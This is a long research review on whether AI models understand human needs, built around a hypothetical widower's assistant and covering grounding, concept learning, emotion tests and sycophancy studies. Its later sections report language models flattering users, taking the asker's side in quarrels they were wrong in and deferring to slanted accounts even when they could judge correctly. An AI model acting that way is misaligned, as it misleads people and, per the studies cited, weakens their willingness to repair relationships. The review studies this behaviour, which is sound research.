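| No direct link to senses or movement | 16 | 28 |
| Senses | 4 | 24 |
| Movement | 2 | 20 |

Only GPT-4 had any success on the senses and movement. Training on pictures again seemed to help. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales connected with sight. Gemini, which had also learned from pictures, showed a weaker version of the same pattern when compared with the text-only PaLM. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the pictures may not explain all of its advantage.

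The scale closest to many needs covers sensations inside the body, such as hunger or a pounding heart. On this scale, GPT-4 agreed with individual people almost as much as they agreed with each other. The gap was only a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with almost two for GPT-3.5 and four for Gemini. Photographs can't show what hunger feels like, so a machine apparently doesn't need to sense such things to learn which words people associate with them.

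Movement was harder, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom describe their movements or because learning about movement depends more on having a body. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains. They would like to see similar tests of what training on sounds or smells adds.

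*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation, that the information is missing from the text. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings and tested it on English words. The pattern of similarities between words in its ratings correlated with the human pattern at 0.19 before the training and 0.72 after it. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also raised the correlation for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model improved without a body, using better information from people who have one. However, training on questions and answers about the same features barely improved its ratings, so the training on ratings may have taught it more about how to fill in a rating scale than about how bodies work.

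Newer models do much better on the senses without special training. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. These three models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.88 on the senses. On the one scale about movement, the correlations were only 0.39, 0.43 and 0.12, respectively, and larger models weren't reliably better. The best model's average over all the scales was 0.76. *The Grounding Gap* gives the corresponding figure between groups of people as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the remaining gap may be modest or almost nothing.

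The same models did far worse when nobody told them what to pay attention to. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four categories and, for each word, compared how often the models and people given the same task produced answers in each category. Two groups of people would agree almost perfectly, at about 0.97, but no model's agreement with people exceeded 0.37. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar results.

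Some of this gap may come from the method. The people in the first experiment answered in German, and a model that answers ten times is a poor substitute for a crowd of different people. A language model also did the sorting, though replacing it with human sorters hardly changed the scores. But the result fits what Chlapanis and colleagues found: two smaller models contained internal patterns that tracked people's ratings of emotion and sensation. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for inner states in one model, its answers mentioned inner states more often. The models had some of the relevant knowledge, but it was missing from their answers, much as the blind people knew the colour of a lemon but sorted the fruit without using it.

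An assistant might therefore answer correctly when asked whether the widower's back pain could be why he no longer goes out, but fail to consider the pain when asked to arrange his week.

Knowing about bodies is also different from being able to use one. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine models that process both pictures and text by having them control a body with arms and legs. The legs and feet hit something in 28 to 45% of steps. In one case an arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view a few frames earlier, and the model never detected the contact. But the models received only camera images and a written history, with no sense of touch or of where their limbs were. A person with numb limbs would be clumsy too, so the failures may be due more to missing signals than to how the models learned.

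### Pain, sleep, touch and company

Understanding a need can mean knowing that someone has it, knowing how much it matters to them compared with other things, or knowing what it is like to have it. The evidence is different for each.

A machine can often know that a need exists without having felt it. The widower will say that his back hurts, a bed sensor can record his three hours of sleep, and many books explain that the bereaved may miss being touched. People born unable to feel pain provide a direct test of whether the experience is necessary. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied a small group of these patients, who rated the painfulness of situations they read about much as other people did and recognised pain in faces about as well. But they tended to underestimate the pain when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. They could judge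 pain without having felt it as long as someone who had felt it supplied the words or the expression.

This suggests that an assistant will do worst when the widower gives no sign of what he feels. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that people can't put all their bodily sensations into words, and that researchers have only recently developed ways to measure the inner senses. Texts may therefore contain little about some sensations. It also cites an argument that language models learn a collective picture of human experience and can't predict one person's inner state. Giving the machine a body might not fill this gap. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which concerns acting in the world, from internal embodiment, which concerns the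 body's own condition, including pain and tiredness. Cameras and robot arms provide only the external kind.

Knowing how much a need matters is harder, and helping someone often depends on it. A stronger painkiller might make the widower too drowsy to talk to his grandson. A visit from his sister would give him company and probably a hug, but he would lose the quiet he needs for his afternoon nap. To choose well, the assistant has to know whether he would give up the nap for a hug, but it doesn't have to know how a hug feels. A neighbour who has had a bad back might guess that the pain is worst at night, when nothing distracts him from it, and so think the painkiller matters more at bedtime. But the assistant could learn that from what people have written, and the neighbour's back pain may have been different from the widower's. Both would learn more from what the widower says and what he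 puts up with. No study described here tested whether models weigh one bodily need against another as people do.

A machine may never know what a need feels like. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she would learn something new when she first saw red. If they are right, the blind people in Bedny's experiments also lack something, however well they reason about the colour of bananas. But Mary could still have matched the widower's tie to his suit. Doctors treat kidney stones they have never had, and men deliver babies. Having felt a need mostly helps someone guess whether another person has it and how badly, and other evidence can often replace those guesses.

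The exception is the need for company from someone who has had the same experience. When the widower needs advice about sleep, it doesn't matter whether the adviser has ever lain awake. But at other times he may need to sit with someone whose wife has also died. Even an accurate description of grief would not make the assistant that person, and it would be lying if it told him it knew how he felt. It could still understand that he needed this company, and find out whether the man at the newspaper kiosk was a widower too.

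## Do human-like concepts help a machine learn human values?

Suppose the widower's assistant learns that he minds when a neighbour reads his post. It needs to treat reading his post and listening to his telephone messages as alike to predict that he would also mind her doing the second. People group the two acts together because both invade his privacy. A machine that grouped acts by the objects involved might instead put reading his post with bringing it in from the doormat. Researchers have tested how much such differences matter by giving learners concepts that resemble people's to different degrees and measuring how well each learns what people value.

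### Learning from fifty actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and buying a cup of coffee. They recruited 400 people online. Half judged how similar pairs of actions were, and the other half each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers call all ten qualities "human values", though some, such as difficulty, are not values in the ordinary sense.

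The researchers also obtained similarities between the actions from 20 language models, either by calculating them or by asking the models. Their correlations with the human judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4's the highest.

A simple learning program then used each model's similarities as its fixed concepts. At each of 1,000 steps, the program was given ten actions, chose one and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. The program's only information about the actions was how similar they were, so it could predict the rating of an untried action only from the ratings of similar ones. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

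The table shows how strongly the human-likeness of a program's concepts correlated with the average rating of the actions it chose.

| Quality | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Effect on social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
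| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like concepts mostly helped more with new actions than with familiar ones, which a program could learn about by trying them. Programs with more human-like concepts also chose fewer new actions that people had rated below 50 for morality. While learning, they chose slightly more actions rated below 50, but Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra ones were rated just below 50 and that these programs chose far fewer of the worst actions. The widower will forgive a clumsy question sooner than a call to his employer, so an assistant that learns on the job should also make slightly more small mistakes if that means far fewer serious ones.

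The exception was difficulty, where human-like concepts did not reliably help predict how hard people would find a new action. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so there is less of a shared human view to learn. Many needs may also depend on the individual. A month alone could help one bereaved man and endanger another, and the average person's concepts would not be enough for a machine to tell the two men apart.

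The researchers also ran a control experiment in which the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. While learning this task, a program that judged similarity by length averaged 80, against 70 for one that used the human similarities, so human concepts are not better for learning everything. When the reward was morality, the length-based program averaged 44 and chose 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps, while the program with human similarities averaged 80 and chose 38. On new actions, the length-based program did slightly worse than the other even at predicting length, apparently because its results depended heavily on which actions the researchers had set aside for the test.

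### Why the wrong similarities cause mistakes

Wynn and colleagues also give a mathematical account of these errors. In a simplified case, a learner knows the scores of two acts and has to predict the score of a third, which it considers equally similar to both:

prediction = *c* × (*y*₀ + *y*₁) / (*s* + *p*)

Here *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the known scores, *c* is the similarity of the new act to each known one, and *p* is the similarity of the known acts to each other. The variance, *s*, measures how widely the learner expects scores to vary.

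Suppose people have scored two thefts at −2 and −3 on a scale from −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very good), and that *s* is 1 and *p* is 0.5. A learner that represents a third theft as similar to these two (*c* = 0.8) predicts about −2.7. A learner that represents it as less similar (*c* = 0.3) predicts −1.0, a minor fault, from the same two scores.

Misjudging how the new act relates to the old ones causes larger errors than misjudging how the old ones relate to each other. If the first learner set *c* too low by 0.4, its prediction would move from −2.7 to −1.3, whereas setting *p* too high by the same amount would move it only to −2.1. The experiment with human ratings showed the same pattern. For morality, a program's success on new actions correlated at 0.77 with how human-like its similarities between new and familiar actions were, but at only 0.50 with how human-like its similarities among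 the familiar actions were.

A poor set of concepts can be worse than none. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues started with perfect similarities between actions and replaced more and more of them with random ones. The programs chose worse actions as a result, and past a certain point they did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately. A learner without concepts has to discover that each theft is wrong, but it doesn't conclude from a theft that buying coffee is wrong too.

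The simulations make the benefit look more certain than it is. The researchers calculated the perfect similarities from the moral scores, so these similarities already contained the answer. The human similarities may have contained part of it too, since people probably find stealing a quarter and cheating a taxi driver alike partly because both are wrong. The benefit can still be real, because a machine that acquired evaluative concepts such as selfishness would have the same advantage. But human-like concepts of plainer things, such as doors and telephones, might not help as much.

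The language models with more human-like concepts may have done better because of other strengths. Wynn and colleagues tested this by blending increasing proportions of the human similarities into each model's own, while keeping the rest of the learner the same. The learner's choices improved as the human share increased.

The effect almost disappeared when language models chose the actions themselves. Nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, read a list of past actions and rewards and picked the next action. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, which left little room for better concepts to help, and the correlation between human-like concepts and reward fell to 0.10. These models had already learned from people that stealing is wrong. The task would be even easier for newer models, so a useful repeat of the experiment would need cases they get wrong.

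### When unlike concepts work too

A much larger study, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures were. It then measured how well each model learned new categories from between one and 80 examples. The most human-like models learned best, but the least human-like also did well, and those in the middle did worst.

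Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this shape from information theory. Imagine a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher describes it by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or a fish?" If the two have different concepts, some of the answers will be wrong by the student's way of seeing things. Let *ε* be the proportion that are. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

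1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

If the teacher and student always agree, each answer carries one bit of information. If they disagree about one answer in ten, each carries about 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. If they disagree about half, the answers carry no information. But if they disagree about nine in ten, each answer again carries about 0.53 bits, because a student who knows this can reverse each answer.

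The real models may not have worked this way. A model whose concepts were merely unrelated to ours would disagree with us about half the time, which puts it at the bottom of the U. To do well for the reason the theory gives, the least human-like models would have had to disagree with people systematically. Some of them may instead have had good concepts of their own.

The U was also higher at the human-like end. On photographs that most vision models get wrong, the five most human-like models by one measure were right 60% of the time, compared with 31% for the five least human-like and 10% for five from the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that likeness to people is often sufficient for learning well from few examples but isn't necessary. Likeness explained about 20% of the differences in how well models learned from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of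 clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which looked least like the pictures used to measure how human-like the models were.

### From pictures to values

The result may not carry over to values. If it did, a machine with very alien concepts might learn what people value as readily as one with human concepts. A vision model can recognise cats by features that people ignore, because cats share many features. But what makes an act intrusive depends on how people see it, so a machine that ignores the human way of grouping acts may have no other basis for learning which acts are intrusive. The simulations of Wynn and colleagues fit this, since performance declined as the concepts became less human-like and did not recover.

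But those simulations put concepts unlike ours at a disadvantage. The researchers made the concepts less human by scrambling them, whereas a machine that had built its own knowledge would have orderly, useful concepts. The programs also could not revise the similarities they were given when their predictions failed. And the 20 language models had all learned from human text. Neither paper tested a capable learner with well-organised concepts of its own, which is the case that matters most to those who think the knowledge a machine builds for itself may be enough.

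Such a learner could probably correct its mistakes if people gave it enough feedback, but its mistakes would hurt people, which doesn't happen when a program calls a picture of a cat a dog. If an assistant had to discover separately that the widower minds people reading his post, listening to his messages and looking through his wife's clothes, it would hurt him three times while learning.

It is also doubtful whether human-like concepts are enough for a machine to learn human values. Both studies used averages over many people, and Wynn and colleagues' raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States. A machine that closely matches their average might still misjudge a man whose family mourns differently.

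Later studies of vision give another reason not to rely on a single score for likeness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models on pictures that an attacker had altered slightly to fool them. A model's average likeness to human or animal vision only weakly predicted how well it resisted these attacks, though some specific measures, especially of how models respond to texture and shape, predicted it well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 17 models that resist such attacks unusually well. These models agreed with people's classifications 61 to 73% of the time, while people agreed with each other 86 to 88% of the time, and the more resistant models were no closer to people. These results don't strictly conflict with those of Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who used natural photographs that happen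 to fool models. But they suggest that human-like concepts bring particular benefits and that other benefits need a different source.

### Making concepts more human-like

Comparing existing models can't show what would happen if developers made a model's concepts more human. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) made such a change in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a method called AligNet. They began with people's answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They adjusted one large vision model to give similar answers, then used its answers on a great many new sets of pictures to retrain other models.

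Before the retraining, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit, which have similar colours and textures. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people in 36 to 57% of cases, and the retrained models did so in 66 to 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time. The retrained models also learned better from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs that usually fool such systems. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found, in a separate comparison, that nine AligNet models predicted people's choices better than the originals did (58% against 48%). Eight of the nine had also become more like other vision models.

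Human-like experience helped models match human judgements less than direct training on those judgements did. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures meant to reflect the natural world as people encounter it, matched human judgements poorly.

A human-like *method* of learning did help. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, point out that people have to use the same concepts for many purposes. Someone painting an apple may care about its colour, while someone hungry may care that it is a fruit. They therefore trained a network on thousands of small tasks that each required it to work out a new rule from a few pictures. Its concepts became more like people's, although it had no body or childhood and its training included no human similarity judgements. A second network,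 trained on the same tasks without having to work out the rule each time, usually matched people less well. People still influenced what the first network learned, because the tasks came from the concepts of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with human captions.

Training language models to be assistants seems to have a similar effect. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, 2025) compared more than 75 models on the odd-one-out task. Training to follow instructions was among the strongest predictors of human-like concepts, while model size and also training on pictures made little difference.

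None of these studies tested whether the improved models were better at learning what someone wants. Work on robots comes closer. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three movements of a robot arm at a time and asked which two were most alike. Someone might say that two quite different-looking movements were alike because both kept a cup away from a laptop. The robot used these answers to learn which features of a movement matter before learning what each person preferred.

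In simulation, this worked better than learning the features from preferences alone. With ten volunteers the benefit was smaller, but it extended to a person whose similarity judgements the robot had never seen. In the simulations, robots that had learned features from other people's preferences often did worse than robots that started with random ones, because they had picked up features that only happened to correlate with those preferences.

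People can also correct a robot's concepts by talking to it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and uses a language model to revise the list of things it pays attention to. It adds the laptop and other electronic devices, and drops an irrelevant wooden bowl. Twelve volunteers rated it better at understanding their intentions than two rival systems, one that could only add to the list and one that could only remove from it. However, the researchers had told the volunteers which preference to teach. They also report that the method breaks down for personal or unusual preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense. If the widower told such a robot not to touch his wife's chair, it might extend the rule to all the chairs in the house, when he meant to protect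 her chair, her coat and her side of the bed.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers have begun to examine how language models represent moral concepts. Much of this work uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into pairs such as care and harm, or loyalty and betrayal. The results so far are mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models separate these concerns much as people do when they label texts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found that models of up to seven billion parameters separate the concerns, but found no sign that the concerns were related to one another as moral psychology predicts.

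*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether 23 models represent the good and bad sides of each pair as opposites. For loyalty and betrayal, 21 did, which is some evidence that a machine can form a concept as human as betrayal, though these models had been trained on a lot of text about it. Care and harm, the pair that matters most for needs, overlapped in 18 of the 23. The overlap doesn't prove that a model confuses them, since both concern vulnerable people and a smaller part of the representation might still distinguish them. But a simple learner that relied on overall similarity, like the programs in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, could easily apply what it learned about one to the other.

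Training a language model on one value seems to spread to other values that the model represents similarly. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow each of 49 values separately and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values. They tried to predict the changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the changes (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the models' internal patterns when applying the values predicted them better (0.45). What a model learns from training on compassion therefore depends partly on which values it already groups with compassion.

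The models Liu and colleagues studied grouped values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The study didn't compare these groupings with people's, but there are signs that the two differ in important ways. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give bad advice. People have kind friends who still tell them when they are wrong. An assistant that had learned to group kindness with agreement might warmly tell the widower that he was right to keep everyone away.

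## How well do present systems tell what people need from what they ask for?

An assistant that tells the widower he was right to keep everyone away may have misread him, or it may have understood him and told him what he wanted to hear. The first fault calls for better knowledge of people and the second for a different kind of training, so it matters which is more common. Researchers have now tested many language models on the kinds of judgement his case requires.

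### Recognising feelings

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether he will probably feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who is losing his job starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting, and promising to find time later in the week.

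| What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Match situations with the emotions they cause | 78% | 60% |
| Name two emotions that someone feels together or in turn | 85% | 67% |
| Choose helpful ways to think about one's own troubles at work | 86% | 56% |
| Respond to someone else's feelings at work | 75% | 45% |

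The models averaged 81% and people 56%. The human scores come from earlier studies, mostly of students. Some of the questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but memorization can't explain all of their results. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people scored about the same overall on these (63%) as on the originals (62%). But some versions were much easier or harder than the originals. People scored 93% on the new version of the first test, against 69% on the original, and only 47% on the new version of the third, against 68%.

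The right answers came from experts and psychological theories, so a high score means a model agrees with psychologists about fictional people. Each question also supplies the relevant facts in a few sentences. The widower's assistant would have to find those facts in weeks of ordinary talk, and the widower doesn't mention many of them.

### Hearing one side of the story

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this problem in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*. They had a large language model (LLM) act out scenes between several people, one of whom had a hidden motive. For instance, a helpful colleague might be sincere or might be undermining the user. The simulated user then told an assistant what had happened, and the assistant had to say which of two motives the colleague had. The researchers knew the answer because they had assigned the motive.

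When ten people read the user's first message, their majority answer was right in 88% of cases. None of the 12 models, which included versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, exceeded 81%, and guessing would give about 50%. The Claude and Gemma models were right in at most half of the cases. They declined to answer in more than a third, although the researchers had told them to choose.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a majority of ten people will usually do better than one person. One language model played all the characters and marked the answers, so the test may partly measure how well other models recognise its style of acting. But the models' weaknesses would matter in a home. They sometimes needed more detail than people did. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because they gave a model more chances to ask questions but also more chances to adopt the user's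 view. If the widower says that his friends visit only out of duty, his assistant may assume he is right.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that language models answering surveys in place of the public lean towards answers that make a person look good. When the only change was to ask about a third person instead, the models' answers moved closer to people's real answers on most questions. A model with this bias might predict that the widower wants to meet his new grandson because that is what a grandfather is supposed to say.

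### Comfort, advice and listening

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 requests to chatbots and scored the first replies of 18 models. In their opening example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and says to file for unemployment benefits today, while a poor one advises taking time to process the loss and reaching out to friends. To tell such replies apart, the scorers ignored every sentence that only offered comfort and checked whether a useful answer remained.

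In 130 of the requests, some fact, such as an eligibility requirement the person didn't meet, ruled out the obvious answer. These requests come closest to testing whether a system recognizes needs, because the person needed to hear something they hadn't asked about. In another 35, the person was upset and only wanted someone to listen, so offering solutions was a mistake.

| Model | Comfort or encouragement in place of needed help | Advice when the person only wanted to be heard |
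|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

The first column shows progress, since OpenAI's newer model no longer made a mistake that GPT-4o had made in about one case in six. The second column rests on few cases (5.7% is only two replies out of 35), but the failure persists in some otherwise strong models. These models seem to treat a message about a problem as a request for a solution, even when the person has said otherwise. A simple tendency to please is a less likely explanation, because it would have produced sympathy.

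Models did worst where people's aims are hardest to identify. Across all 18 models, replies offered comfort instead of help in 14.1% of the relevant requests about relationships but only 2.8% of those about legal matters. Everyone in the test had stated a goal, and Ariel and Laban scored each reply against it without checking whether the advice was correct. A model could therefore get a perfect score without detecting a need that the person hadn't recognised.

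### Flattery and its effects

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public concern about how much it flattered users. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy. Most earlier tests for sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who want personal advice seldom say anything so easy to check. It therefore compares eight models' replies with advice people had given on the same questions. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the asker's view of the situation in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

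One asker wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls from a longboard and a near miss with a car. A person replied that fear is a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. Only the human reply raised the possibility that the asker needed caution.

The figure for validation is harder to interpret than the one for accepting the asker's view of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the test counts warmth itself as flattery. Yet someone whose wife has just died, for example, should get some sympathy. Cold replies written to score as low as possible passed the test, but most failed a separate check on whether they gave the person an appropriate amount of validation.

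A larger study avoids much of this problem because it measured whether models endorsed what the user had *done*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The readers had decided against the writer every time, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

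The same study then measured how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair things. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a quarrel. Neither a more machine-like style nor telling people whether the advice came from a person or an AI changed the effects significantly.

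People still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, which may explain the harm.

Here, what people wanted clearly worked against what they need. Close relationships are on Gough's list of what all people need, and participants preferred the replies that left them less willing to repair one. However, the experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, so they can't establish that anyone lost a friend or came to depend on the model. They also used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may flatter less. But *SyPS* (2026) found that flattery depends on social cues in the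 user's message, and warns that tests with neutral wording may understate the risk because real users often express distress or a desire for validation.

### Company and care

Some people turn to a model for company rather than advice. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, a Portuguese news report. After adjustment for other factors, those who had used AI this way had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who had not. If 25 in 100 of those who had not were very lonely, for example, about 36 in 100 of those who had would be.

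The survey doesn't show whether AI made young people lonely. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that Gallup's lead researcher, Andrew Dugan, considers it an open question whether loneliness leads young people to AI or AI can deepen their loneliness. In 14 of the countries, the survey used a non-random online sample. In the median country, 93% of those surveyed had a close friend they saw in person.

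The survey's findings about friends may be better evidence of what people need. The share of people with high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rose, but stayed at 32 to 33% regardless of the quality of their online-only friendships. Perhaps online company doesn't fully meet the need, though lonely people may also find it harder to make good friends in person.

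A chatbot that gives a lonely person an enjoyable evening has understood the request. Whether it should also encourage him to ring a friend depends on what caring for someone involves. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, discusses a story by E. M. Forster in which people live alone in small apartments while a Machine supplies their food, sleep and medicine. A son begs his mother to visit him in person, but when she comes she stays only briefly and has little sympathy for him. Christian concludes that real care must leave people able to care for one another and, where possible, eventually to do without the carer.

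Christian also asks what could justify a machine in refusing to give someone what they want. A system that learned a compulsive gambler's aims from his behaviour would help him gamble. A carer might refuse because of her own wishes for him, because he would later thank her, because gambling conflicts with his higher aims, or because it is bad for him by some more objective standard. These reasons require different knowledge. To refuse the widower because he would later be grateful, an assistant would have to predict how he will look back on this month. To refuse because isolation is bad for him by a more objective standard, it would have to know what isolation does to people, whatever he comes to think of it.

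Few AI researchers have made need their subject. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human, treats the concept of need as a limit on what AI can achieve, alongside computing power and public trust. In a related article, Human and Watkins call serving human needs a laudable and seemingly achievable aim, but examine the ethical and practical difficulties before asking what it would take. Their work is conceptual. The tests described above score models against an expert's answer, a hidden motive, a stated goal or a popular vote, not against what would happen to a person who went without something.

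### Whose background the models have

Language models get their background knowledge from people who write a great deal, and it may fit other people less well. A model could easily do well on all of these tests while knowing little about how people mourn in Seoul or Beirut. Psychologists developed the emotional intelligence tests in Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that the answers counted as correct may be inappropriate elsewhere. All of Ariel and Laban's requests were in English, and many of the facts models had to take into account came from American institutions. The human replies in the flattery studies probably reflect American norms too.

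In the Gallup survey, 45% of young Australians who used AI as a companion rated the experience as high quality, compared with only 12% of young Poles who did. The models may serve English speakers better, but Poles may also expect more of a companion or give lower ratings in general. A proper test would have people from each culture judge replies to the same problems, and would compare the models' errors with those of well-meaning foreigners.

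If a widower's family expects the bereaved to keep to themselves for forty days, a model with information mainly about how English speakers mourn might treat the custom as a warning sign. That error would come from a lack of knowledge, so training the model to flatter him less would only make it give its mistaken advice more insistently.

### Misreading people or pleasing them

A model that sides with a user who is in the wrong may not recognise the wrong, or may recognise it and side with him anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing who seems to be asking. If the model judges the same case soundly when the user seems to be uninvolved, it didn't lack the knowledge to recognise the wrong.

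*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested how opinions in a prompt affect models' answers to factual questions. The researchers attributed the same opinion either to the user or to someone else, such as a professor of computer science ("they believe"). The paper reports that a simple statement of the user's opinion was the main thing that swayed models, while the expertise the user claimed hardly mattered. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds, in a review of such findings, that users' opinions could keep models from giving a right answer they had available, and did so more in the first person than in the third.

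*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes a similar test for moral judgements. In one example, a teenager asks whether it was wrong to get mad at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for a "much-needed" night with her coworkers. If a model tells both that they did nothing wrong, it appears to side with whoever is asking, but it might only be accepting each account as true, since the two accounts stress different things.

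In one experiment, Taubenfeld and colleagues let models read the actual scenes instead of the user's account of them. Some leading models then identified the hidden motive almost every time. So these models could understand the situation, and much of their difficulty came from relying on the user's account. This was partly because the account left out information. Even people's majority score was lower when they read the user's message (88%) than when they read the scenes (97%). The models also deferred to the user. When the researchers slanted the account towards the wrong motive without changing the events, the models tended to follow the slant.

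Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they can distinguish flattery from genuine agreement, even when they flatter. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the internal patterns behind the two. The patterns overlapped in a model's early layers but were separate in later ones, and researchers could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the other. Still, recognising that a claim is false is easier than recognising that a lonely man needs company.

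*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models misread people. The researchers asked models to guess what the writers of various messages wanted. For messages about personal problems and quarrels, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses. The researchers then found patterns inside the models that went with these guesses, and adjusting those patterns reduced the models' flattery. The flattery therefore came at least partly from what the models assumed people wanted.

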